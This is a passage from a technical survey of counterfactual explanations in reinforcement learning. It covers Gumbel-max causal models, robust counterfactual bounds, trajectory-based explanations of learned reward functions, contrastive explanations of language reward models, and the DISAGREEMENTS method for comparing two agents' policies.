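With independent noise, each action has its own random number. With shared noise, a single random number $u$ between 0 and 1 decides both outcomes. Action a succeeds if $u$ is below 0.9, and b succeeds if it is below 0.5. With opposed noise, the rule for a is the same, but b succeeds if $u$ is above 0.5. Once we know that a failed, only the last two kinds of occasion remain possible, and their proportions give the bottom row.

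In all three models, action a succeeds 90% of the time and action b 50%. An experimenter can try only one action on each occasion, so no number of experiments could tell the models apart. Statisticians say the data do not identify the counterfactual.

A simulator's programmer can save the random numbers and reuse them, and ACTER does something similar when it replays the original traffic. The result is a true counterfactual about the simulation, but it may depend on arbitrary details of the code. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A common way to sample is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the outcomes' probabilities and see which segment a random number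 falls in. If outcome 2 occurred, the same random number gives outcome 3 under the alternative when the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 when the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

The ambiguity disappears if at least one of the two actions has only one possible outcome. In the gridworld with the ice, the detour always returns 7.29, so an agent that lost 20 on the ice would certainly have earned 7.29 by going up.

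The ambiguity also doesn't affect averages. Every model gives 0.5 if we average the counterfactual chance for b over all the occasions on which the agent took a, including the successes. *Look Back* (2026), which uses counterfactuals to train policies, relies on this property. Any causal model that fits the transition probabilities gives the right training signal on average, and the choice of model affects only how noisy the signal is. The choice still matters when explaining a single episode, because that explanation can't rely on averages.

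### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag proposed a model that gives one definite answer:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + g_s\}, \qquad g_s = -\log(-\log u_s)$$

Each possible next state $s$ gets its own random number $u_s$ between 0 and 1, which the second formula turns into noise with a Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest total becomes the next state. This established method samples states with exactly the right probabilities, so the model can fit any environment with a finite number of states. For abduction, one can draw many sets of noise and keep only those that reproduce what happened.

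In the example, a failed, so $\log 0.1 + g_{\text{fail}}$ was greater than $\log 0.9 + g_{\text{succeed}}$. The noise for failure therefore exceeded the noise for success by more than $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Under b both outcomes are equally probable, so the one with the larger noise occurs, and b would have failed too. The Gumbel-max answer is 0, the same as with shared noise.

This follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag called counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative, and let $p_j$ and $p'_j$ be the same for some other outcome. If

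$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

then the outcome could not have changed from $i$ to $j$. Switching from a to b multiplies the probability of failure by 5 and that of success by 0.56, so a failure could not have become a success.

### Is stability a safe assumption?

Stability rules out some strange results, such as the one in the four-outcome example, where one ordering of the segments changed outcome 2 into outcome 3 even though the alternative made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. When there are only two outcomes, stability also implies monotonicity, an assumption that epidemiologists already use. Monotonicity means that an action that is better on average is never worse on a particular occasion. This is plausible if one hidden quantity, such as the severity of an illness, drives the results of both actions. For example, if the stronger of two drugs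 failed, the weaker one would probably have failed too.

But suppose b works mainly in patients with a mutation that makes them resistant to a. Then the failure of a is evidence that b would have worked, and the right answer is close to 1. Stability is a claim about how the actions work, so a user needs knowledge of the subject to judge it.

Haugh and Singal gave an example in which stability isn't strong enough to rule out an impossible result. Without treatment, the chances of a bad, better or best result are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and with treatment they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient had the "better" result without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. Stability still allows that the patient would have had the "bad" result with treatment, because the chance of "better" falls by a third while the chance of "bad" stays the same. The Gumbel-max formula gives this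 impossible harm a probability of about 6%.

Haugh and Singal also showed that models other than Gumbel-max satisfy stability, which settled a question that Oberst and Sontag had left open. Accepting stability is therefore no particular reason to accept the Gumbel-max probabilities. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) proposed a wider family of models and suggested choosing the one whose estimates have the lowest variance. Lower variance saves computation but does not make a model more likely to be true.

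### A wrong counterfactual that exposed a bad policy

Oberst and Sontag wanted counterfactuals to help doctors check a learned treatment policy before anyone used it. They built a simulator of sepsis patients that tracks four vital signs and allows three treatments. A patient dies if three vital signs are abnormal at once, and leaves hospital when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. They recorded 1,000 simulated patients under a nearly optimal policy, removed glucose levels and diabetes status from the records, and trained a new policy on the remaining data.

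The new policy was much worse than the old one, but it looked better under two standard methods of estimating its performance from the records. It also looked better in the average of the counterfactuals, which came from the same flawed model of the patients.

The individual counterfactuals were more useful. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have survived under the new policy. A doctor could look up those patients' charts. In the case that Oberst and Sontag showed, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five simulated alternatives ended in a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and the other three signs are normal.

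These counterfactuals were false about the patient but still showed what was wrong with the policy. Finding flaws this way doesn't depend much on the choice of causal model, because a doctor checks the result against evidence that was not available to the model. A user without that evidence would have believed that the patient could have lived.

### The best sequence with at most *k* changes

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) used the Gumbel-max model to find which changes to at most $k$ actions in a recorded episode of $T$ steps would have raised the total reward the most.

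They first applied abduction to every recorded step, which gives a counterfactual transition probability $P_{\tau,t}$ for each time $t$ in the episode $\tau$. They then worked backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes still available. At time $t = T-r$ the recorded action was $a_t$, and

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

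The first expression keeps the recorded action, and the second uses one change. With $n$ states, $m$ actions, $T$ steps and $k$ changes, the computation grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$. For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, the product is 16,500, whereas there are more than a million sequences with exactly three changes. The resulting policy reacts to how the alternative episode unfolds, so the same record can yield several explanations.

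Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this method to 73 people with mild to moderate depression, who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-point scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. With three changes of theme allowed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients.

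For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The changes clustered at three points, the first when the patient's symptoms began to worsen again after a partial recovery. The method recommended replacing cognitive restructuring, which teaches patients to question negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages them to become more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible because restructuring is very hard for people with severe symptoms.

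Tsirtsis and colleagues took the small improvements as a sign that most therapists' choices had been almost optimal. The improvements may also have been small because the choice of theme made little difference in the estimated model. The researchers estimated the probabilities for 55 combinations of severity and theme from at most 1,460 sessions. Therapists also chose themes for reasons that a five-point severity score leaves out, so a theme they reserved for difficult patients would look less effective than it was.

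*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the approach to states that vary continuously, such as blood pressure. It uses bijective causal models, in which each value of the noise leads to a different next state, so the noise can be worked out exactly from the next state observed. The paper shows that no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. Its method, a version of the search algorithm A\*, explores the most promising options first and finds the best sequence as long as small changes in the state have limited effects.

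Recovering the noise is not enough to identify the counterfactual. Suppose one dose of insulin leaves a patient's glucose at $5+u$, where $u$ is random noise distributed symmetrically around zero. Another dose might leave it at $4+u$ or at $4-u$, and no trial could distinguish these because both give the same distribution of readings. If the reading after the first dose was 6, then $u$ was 1, and the other dose would have given 5, which is normal, or 3, which is too low. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) proves that, for one class of models, being able to recover the noise is enough if a further condition holds on how the noise carries over from one context to another.

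### Reporting a range

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, chose to report every answer that fits the data. Let $q$ be the probability of what happened under the action taken, and $p$ the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative. With no assumptions about the causal model, the counterfactual probability $\tilde P$ can lie anywhere in the range

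$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-q)}{q}\right) \;\le\; \tilde P \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

After $a$ fails, $q$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.5, so the range runs from 0 to 1. If $a$ had succeeded, $q$ would be 0.9 and the range would be only 0.44 to 0.56. The range tends to be widest after improbable events, which are the ones people most want explained.

An earlier method found such ranges by searching over every kind of occasion, like the rows of the table above. A board with 16 squares and four moves has $16^{64}$ kinds, or about $10^{77}$, so a simple formula was an advance.

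Ranges that wide soon become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues added two assumptions, stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely under another action, and that a possible outcome that did not occur never becomes more likely. They introduced it because, in a small example, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of an outcome that did not occur from 0.6 to 0.65. Without assumptions, this probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but with both it must be exactly 0.6.

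The narrowed ranges are robust only if you accept the assumptions. If success and failure are the same two states after either action, stability alone reduces the answer for a and b to 0, which rules out the patient with the resistant disease. Lally and colleagues let experts remove assumptions that don't fit, and removing them made little difference on average in their test environments. In the most random one, a gridworld where moves often go wrong, the average width of the ranges was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither.

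They then searched for policies with the best worst-case reward over the whole range. On Frozen Lake, the game with slippery ice, these policies had a worst-case value of 37, compared with 3 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The robust policies were chosen for their worst-case reward, so the gap shows how much a user risks by trusting one causal model, not that robust policies usually do better. They also tend to stay on the recorded path unless an alternative is clearly better, because the result of repeating the recorded actions is certain.

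These calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, dropped that assumption and estimated the probabilities from recorded trajectories. For a policy in a gridworld with a true value of 333, they obtained these average ranges:

| Trajectories used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
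|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

Most of the range comes from not knowing the causal model, so it would remain even with enough data to determine the probabilities exactly.

The same paper looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have reached a target reward under every model in the range. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. In one gridworld episode that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. More than 60% of paths reached it when two actions were changed. Most of these tests used 100,000 trajectories, so the ranges would be far wider for a dataset as small as the 73 therapy records.

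### When the recorded episode stops mattering

The Gumbel-max answer also depends on how the states are described. If a patient's state includes the last drug given, "recovered after a" and "recovered after b" are different states with separate noise, so the failure of a provides no information about b. The answer then rises from 0 to 0.5, although the patient and the drugs are the same.

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that whenever the recorded step and the alternative step have no possible next state in common, the Gumbel-max model gives the alternative its ordinary transition probabilities. This becomes more common over long episodes, as the alternative drifts away from what happened, and from then on the supposed counterfactual is just a new simulation.

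Kazemi and colleagues address this by restricting the search to alternatives from which some path leads back to an influenced step within $k$ steps (this $k$ is unrelated to the number of changed actions). The recorded episode influences a step of an alternative if the episode and the alternative share at least one possible next state at that time.

The restriction can exclude the best advice. In a simulated epidemic with one infected person, nine healthy people and 20 vaccines, the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating the infected person at the start would have ended the epidemic, but the method found this obvious improvement only at $k = 8$, where the restriction no longer has any effect. In a gridworld where the agent had fallen into a dangerous square, the method found no improvement until $k$ reached 7.

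A simulated path can stop reflecting the record, which matters only if the record could have revealed something about what happens on that path. If the chance events on the new path are independent of those on the old one, a fresh simulation is correct. If the record contains evidence of something lasting, such as an aggressive cancer, that evidence should still affect the simulation after the paths separate. Haugh and Singal's model can preserve this evidence because it represents the patient's condition as a hidden state, which abduction infers from the whole history. Forcing the alternative to stay near the record doesn't add such a state to a model that lacks one.

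### Agents that act in words

Researchers have also applied the Gumbel-max model to language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities. The noise is then in the agent's choices, not its environment. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argued that this works badly for agents. Suppose an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, and option 2 had meant facing the animal, the Gumbel-max model would still make "2" more likely because the agent picked "2" with the bear. The agent's cautious choice would therefore count as evidence that it would have acted recklessly with the lion.

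Their method classifies the action by its meaning, for example as cautious or brave. It infers the noise behind that category, predicts the category in the new situation, and then favours actions in the predicted category. In one test, GPT-2 XL completed 250 short biographies, and the researchers altered its internal processing so that it would write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level method. In a test with Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 2% and 32% of cases, respectively.

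The comparison favours the new method because the method uses the category in its inference and is then scored on whether the category stays the same. The method also bypasses the process that generates the tokens, so its answer is what an agent would do if its caution carried over from bears to lions, rather than what the program would have written with the same random numbers. Pona and colleagues did not test whether language models carry caution over in this way.

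## What can counterfactual trajectories show about a learned reward function?

An agent can follow its reward function perfectly and still behave badly if the reward function is wrong. Showing that alternative trajectories earn less reward would then only make the bad behaviour look justified.

Developers often can't write down a reward function that captures what they want, so they have a program learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers the reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. In preference-based learning, it uses people's choices between pairs of trajectories or, for a language model, pairs of answers. Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or choices, so the program may learn one that rewards the wrong thing. A policy trained on that function then has the same flaw. Watching the policy doesn't show whether a flaw came from the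 reward function or from the policy's own training.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, proposed Counterfactual Trajectory Explanations as a way to examine the reward function itself. Each explanation pairs a short stretch of an agent's trajectory with an alternative that branches off from the same state, and gives the average reward per step of each. Like RACCER's counterfactuals, the alternative is always reachable. In their illustration, a car that drives straight on gets a reward of 4 and a car that swerves gets 2. A user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

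### Six criteria for a good pair

Let $t_o$ be the original stretch, $t_c$ the alternative, and $\bar R(t)$ the average reward the learned function assigns to the states in $t$. Wehner and colleagues adapted six criteria from earlier research on explanation.

| Criterion | Measure | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | $\lvert \bar R(t_o) - \bar R(t_c) \rvert$ | High |
| Proximity | Distance $D(t_o, t_c)$ between the two trajectories | Low |
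| Diversity | Difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time, starting state and direction | High |
| State importance | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ in the starting state $s$ | High |
| Realisticness | $\bar R(t_c) - \bar R(t_o)$ | High |
| Sparsity | $\text{len}(t_o) + \text{len}(t_c)$ | Low |

The distance matches each step of one trajectory with the most similar step of the other:

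$$D(t_o,t_c) = \max\{d(t_o,t_c),\, d(t_c,t_o)\}, \qquad d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \text{dist}(a,b)$$

Here $\text{dist}$ compares two steps by adding up the differences in the agent's position, its action and the positions of other people on the board. "Direction" in the diversity measure means whether the alternative has a higher or lower reward than the original, and a pair scores higher if most earlier pairs had the opposite direction.

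State importance should be highest where the policy strongly favours some actions. (The paper calls its measure negative entropy, but the printed formula has an extra minus sign, which makes it plain entropy. That is highest where the policy is least sure. If the code has the same sign, the search favoured the wrong states.)

The method rescales each criterion to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum to get the pair's quality value $\rho$. Wehner and colleagues suggested choosing the weights in a calibration phase, by generating explanations with many random sets of weights and keeping the set whose explanations a particular user learns the most from.

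The criteria conflict with one another. An alternative that differs little from the original usually earns a similar reward, so pairs with high validity tend to do badly on proximity. They also tend to do badly on sparsity, because longer trajectories have more time to diverge. The chosen pair usually does poorly on diversity. In a test with 1,000 random sets of weights, it ranked on average above 80% of the candidates on validity but above only 37% on diversity.

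Realisticness overlaps with validity. Both scores rise if an alternative earns 2 more reward than the original, but if it earns 2 less, validity rises and realisticness falls. The name "realisticness" is also loose, since the formula doesn't measure how likely the policy is to take the alternative's actions. The formula relies on the assumption that a policy trained on a reward function will tend to produce trajectories that score well on it.

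### Searching for the pair

The main method, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, resembles RACCER's tree search, but it scores whole pairs of trajectories.

1. Start from one state of the original trajectory, and choose a branch of actions as RACCER does, but ignore actions to which the policy gives a probability of 0.3% or less.
2. Continue with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
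3. Cut the original to the same length as the alternative, compute $\rho$ for the pair, and pass the score back up the tree.
4. After ten rounds, commit to the action with the best estimated score. Repeat until the alternative ends.
5. Do this for every state of the original trajectory, and keep the pair with the highest $\rho$.

A simpler method, Deviate and Continue, samples three actions from the policy, each leading away from the original path, and then follows the policy with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. It also tries every starting state and keeps the best pair. The baseline picks a random starting state and takes random actions.

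| Method | Average quality value | Seconds per pair | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.76 |
| Deviate and Continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 4.96 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.41 |

Wehner and colleagues chose trajectories over single states partly because single states can't show plans that take several steps. But trajectories from the best-scoring method averaged less than three steps, in episodes of 75 steps, which is too short to show much of a plan.

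### When an average hides the cause

Suppose an agent has to rescue people from a burning building. In the original trajectory it takes one ordinary step and then rescues somebody. In the alternative it takes an ordinary step, stands on the person's square, steps off again and then makes the rescue. The trajectories differ in one event, standing on a person, and in length. The user sees an average reward of 5 for the original and 2.5 for the alternative. At least three reward functions would give these averages (the numbers are invented):

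| Reward function | Ordinary step | Standing on a person | Rescue | Original, 2 steps | Alternative, 4 steps | Original extended to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | −4 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C | −2 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A user would probably conclude that the function penalises standing on people. That is true of B, but A neither rewards nor penalises it, and C rewards it. With A, the average falls only because the same 10 points are spread over more steps.

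The definition of a Counterfactual Trajectory Explanation allows the two trajectories to differ in length, but the algorithms cut the original to match the alternative. The last column shows that unequal lengths can let the user distinguish A, B and C. If the original continues for two more ordinary steps, the alternative does equally well under A, worse under B and better under C.

Two trajectories of equal length can still mislead if they stop too early. After three steps, the agent in the alternative hasn't yet made its rescue. Under C, the original's average reward is then 2.67 and the alternative's is −0.67, so standing on a person again looks bad, although C rewards it. This three-step pair has a validity of 3.33, compared with 1 for the four-step pair, and is sparser because it is shorter. A search that favors validity and sparsity will tend to pick the misleading pair.

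Printing the reward for each step would solve the problem in this example. Reward decomposition would not be available, because a learned reward function usually outputs a single number with no labelled parts.

### Teaching the reward to a stand-in for a person

Wehner and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld much like this one. The board has 36 squares, seven people to rescue, some obstacles and a fire extinguisher. The true reward is 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. A policy trained on this reward generated 1,000 demonstrations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning then used these demonstrations to learn a new reward function and a new policy together. The reward function learns to tell the demonstrations from the new policy's trajectories, while the new policy learns to produce trajectories that are indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

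Each generation method produced 1,000 explanations of the learned reward. The researchers trained a neural network on 800 of them instead of showing them to people. The network received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher. It learned to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference in average reward between the two trajectories in a pair.

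Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the results on unseen pairs. When the test pairs came from the same method as the training pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at least 0.95 for all three methods. It was much lower on a combined test set, with 200 pairs from each method:

| Network trained on pairs from | Correlation for average rewards | Correlation for differences |
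|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions account for about 36% of the variation in the rewards. A third of the combined set was the kind of data the network had trained on, so the network probably did worse on the rest. Wehner and colleagues suggested that the features leave out details, that the pairs don't cover enough situations, and that the learned reward is noisy, often giving different rewards to apparently similar situations.

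The experiment shows that carefully chosen pairs teach the network more than random ones, but not that counterfactuals help, because even the random baseline pairs an original trajectory with an alternative from the same state. A fairer control would train the network on twice as many unrelated trajectories with their rewards. Wehner proposed this comparison for a future study with people.

To find out which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights and checked which weights went with better predictions. Validity mattered most. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance helped moderately, and sparsity hardly helped or did slight harm. But the most successful set gave sparsity a weight of 0.85, validity and proximity 0.98 each, and realisticness 0.30. The researchers thought sparsity's high weight might be due to chance, since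 they had tried only 30 sets.

### What the stand-in leaves out

The network measures how much information about the reward the explanations contain. Researchers use a similar substitute for a human reader when they judge a policy summary by having a program rebuild the policy from it. A person may be unable to extract the same information. Nobody will study 800 pairs, and the network is given 46 features that a person would have to notice unaided. But people know in advance that rescues probably matter, and they often learn from a few examples.

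The learner also affects which explanations work best. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, it learned more from Deviate and Continue than from the Monte Carlo search, and realisticness became the most important criterion for pairs from that search. These rankings may well change again for people. Sparsity in particular could be crucial, because people can compare only a few things at once.

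Predicting rewards is also a different task from finding flaws. If the agent rarely stands on people, a user could ignore the reward for it and still predict most averages well. The thesis has some informal evidence on finding flaws. Wehner and a few test subjects noticed that the learned function sometimes gave no credit for using the extinguisher, and often gave higher rewards when the agent stood on a person. New demonstrations could correct these mistakes. But Wehner already knew the true reward, which makes mistakes much easier to recognise.

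The method needs a policy trained on the learned reward, both to produce the original trajectories and to guide the search, so a developer can't use it to check a reward function before training an agent on it, which is when a check would be safest. The explanations also stay close to what that policy does, so they may miss flaws that would matter to another agent.

No later study seems to have tested Counterfactual Trajectory Explanations on people. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng et al., 2024) re-examined a different method that also explains decisions with trajectories. Its human study suggests that the method's explanations are harder to interpret in more complex environments, so results from a small gridworld may not carry over.

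*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) offers a suitable design for the missing test. Participants gave a robot arm new demonstrations to correct a reward function it had learned incorrectly. In some conditions they received an explanation of which feature the robot had misunderstood, and in another they only watched it act on the faulty reward. The researchers trained a new reward function on each person's demonstrations and measured how well the resulting behaviour scored on the true reward. The same procedure could show whether counterfactual trajectories serve their purpose of helping people repair a reward function.

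People can judge reward functions better with help. In a user study for *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to select reward functions that would improve a policy. They succeeded 65% of the time on average when they saw only the functions, 93% when given a score for how well each function agreed with preferences between trajectories, and only slightly more, 95%, when a visual display was added. A single score may therefore provide much of the help people need to choose between reward functions, though it wouldn't show them what to fix.

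### Reward models for language models

Wehner also suggested explaining the reward models that developers use to train language models, by comparing an original sentence with an altered one. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to make it worse, or the rejected one to make it better, in one of 15 respects, such as harmlessness or clarity. A rewrite that flips the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual. This kind of reward model scores an answer as a whole, so there is no average over steps that a reader could misread.

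In one example, two reward models preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. The first switched its preference when GPT-4o made the answer less assertive or less appropriate in tone, while the second switched only when the answer became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second had the more trustworthy basis for its preference. Nobody could have seen this from the original answers. But the second model gave a higher reward to a refusal to help with betting on dog fights when GPT-4o made the refusal disrespectful to the user. Two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, also tended to prefer disrespectful versions.

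The ambiguity in the burning building example can also arise here, because a rewrite may change more than its label says. If a less assertive answer is also longer, either change could have caused the reward model's preference to flip. A flip isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a good reward model should change its preference when an answer becomes harmful. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) therefore searches for answers that the reward model misjudges, using the model's own scores to guide the search.

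*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's preferences in words. During training, the system alters the answers and checks the reward model's new scores, so explanations are not rewarded merely for sounding right. The resulting explanations predicted the reward models' preferences more accurately, and the researchers used the biases these explanations revealed to make the reward models harder to exploit.

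## Where do two policies disagree, and which disagreements matter?

A developer who corrects a faulty reward function and retrains the agent has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. Someone choosing between two self-driving systems faces a similar decision. An average score settles it only if everyone agrees on what to score. Some passengers would accept a little more risk for a faster journey, so the person choosing needs to see how each system drives.

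Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of two agents can fail to show where the agents disagree. Amitai and Amir pointed out in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents may act alike in the states that both rate as important, such as the approach to a motorway exit, so their summaries can look alike even if they drive differently for the rest of the journey. If the summaries instead show different situations, with one car overtaking a lorry and the other leaving the motorway, the viewer can't tell what either car would have done in the other's place.

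Separate summaries can be enough for comparing very different agents. Before their main study, Amitai and Amir checked that HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare agents whose skill differed substantially. In the user study for *From Actions to Words*, participants matched summaries to three agents that differed even more: one headed for its goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. Comparison is harder when both agents are reasonably good.

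### Letting one agent lead

Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm shows both agents in the same disagreement state, a state $s$ where $\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$. Checking every state is feasible only in very small environments, so the algorithm looks for disagreements while one of the agents is acting.

1. Start an episode with one agent, the leader, in control. In each state, ask the other agent, the disagreer, what it would do.
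2. If the two choose the same action, take it and move on.
3. If they choose different actions, save the state, let the disagreer act for $h$ steps, and record the states it reaches.
4. Restore the saved state and let the leader take its own action.
5. After ten episodes, pair each of the disagreer's branches with what the leader did from the same state.
6. Swap the roles and repeat.
7. For each choice of leader, rank the pairs and show the top five as video clips.

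COViz works similarly with a single agent, but the agent's policy can undo the forced action a moment later. DISAGREEMENTS mostly avoids this because the disagreer stays in control for all $h$ steps and returns to the leader's path only if its own policy leads there.

Each agent needs a turn as leader because the leader determines which parts of the environment both agents encounter. If a cautious driver leads, the faster driver has only a few steps to weave through heavy traffic before the simulator returns it to the cautious driver's path.

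Swapping which agent leads doesn't help with states that neither agent reaches. In Suau's corridor, the agent that checks for its key and the one that has stopped checking take the same path from the usual start, so the algorithm would find no disagreements either way. One could instead let an exploration policy like that of Frost and colleagues lead, and query both agents along the way.

The definition also suits some agents better than others. Amitai and Amir required both agents to always take the action with the highest Q-value. With continuous actions, nearly every state would be a disagreement state, because two networks almost never output exactly the same value for an action such as a steering angle.

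### From Q-values to a ranking

A few episodes can contain far more disagreements than anyone would want to watch. In their first version, from 2021, Amitai and Amir considered ranking them by how strongly each agent objected to the other's action. They divided each action's Q-value by the sum over all actions to get the agent's confidence $C(s,a)$, and defined

$$Im(s) = \left|C^L(s,a_L) - C^L(s,a_D)\right| + \left|C^D(s,a_D) - C^D(s,a_L)\right|$$

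where $L$ is the leader, $D$ the disagreer, and $a_L$ and $a_D$ are the actions they chose. They set this score aside because strong objections can concern something trivial. One car might overtake a lorry on the left and another on the right, each with a low estimate for the other's choice, and a few seconds later both would be in the same place.

They therefore scored where the disagreement leads. This is last-state importance, the score that COViz also uses, but with two agents it needs a common scale. One agent's Q-values might run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 5,000, just because their rewards differ in size. The 2022 version of the algorithm rescales each agent's values so that they lie between 0 and 1:

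$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

Here $\min Q$ and $\max Q$ are that agent's lowest and highest Q-values over all states and actions. An agent's value for a state, $V^L(s)$ or $V^D(s)$, is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The algorithm adds up the two agents' values for each end state and takes the difference:

$$V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s), \qquad Im = \left|V(s^L_{+h}) - V(s^D_{+h})\right|$$

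where $s^L_{+h}$ is the state the leader reaches after $h$ steps and $s^D_{+h}$ the one the disagreer reaches.

The rescaling depends on each agent's two most extreme Q-values, so a single outlier can distort it. Suppose that an agent's Q-values usually lie between 0 and 10, but it once estimated −990 for a crash. After rescaling, everything from 0 to 10 falls between 0.99 and 1. That agent's opinion then hardly affects the ranking, while another agent without such an outlier decides it almost alone. (The 2021 version divided by the largest absolute value, which has the same weakness.)

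Three further rules keep the clips varied. No two pairs in a summary may begin or end in the same state. The algorithm drops a pair if the leader and disagreer were in the same state one step before the end, since they had practically reunited. Two clips may share at most three states in the game Frogger and five on a simulated highway, the two environments Amitai and Amir used. The window was five steps in Frogger and ten on the highway.

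### Agreement about which agent ended up better

The following numbers are invented. In both disagreements, each agent sees a difference of 0.5 between the two end states.

| Disagreement | Who is valuing | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the leader's end state | Leader | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| | Disagreer | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| | **Sum** | **1.5** | **0.5** |
| Each prefers its own end state | Leader | 0.9 | 0.4 |
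| | Disagreer | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | **Sum** | **1.2** | **1.2** |

When both prefer the leader's end state, the importance is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$. When each prefers its own end state, the importance is $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, and the algorithm would rank this disagreement last.

Amitai and Amir intended the score to be high when both agents agree about which end state is better. But the formula implies that the ranking favours differences in skill and can hide differences in preference. If one car's policy favours the fast lane and another's favours an empty lane, each car may end up in the lane its policy favours, and their opposing evaluations of the end states cancel out. A passenger with preferences of their own would most want to see this sort of disagreement. Saulières also described the algorithm as measuring disagreement about ability, whereas *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences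 of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) tries to identify disagreements that come from preferences.

A high score can also mean that one agent's value estimates contradict its own choice. In the first disagreement, the disagreer ended up in a state that it values at 0.2 after turning down a path to one that it values at 0.7. If its estimates were accurate, this would happen only through bad luck or because it expected to gain or save enough reward along the way to make up the difference. The score may therefore be good at finding a weak agent's mistakes, at least where little reward is at stake within the window.

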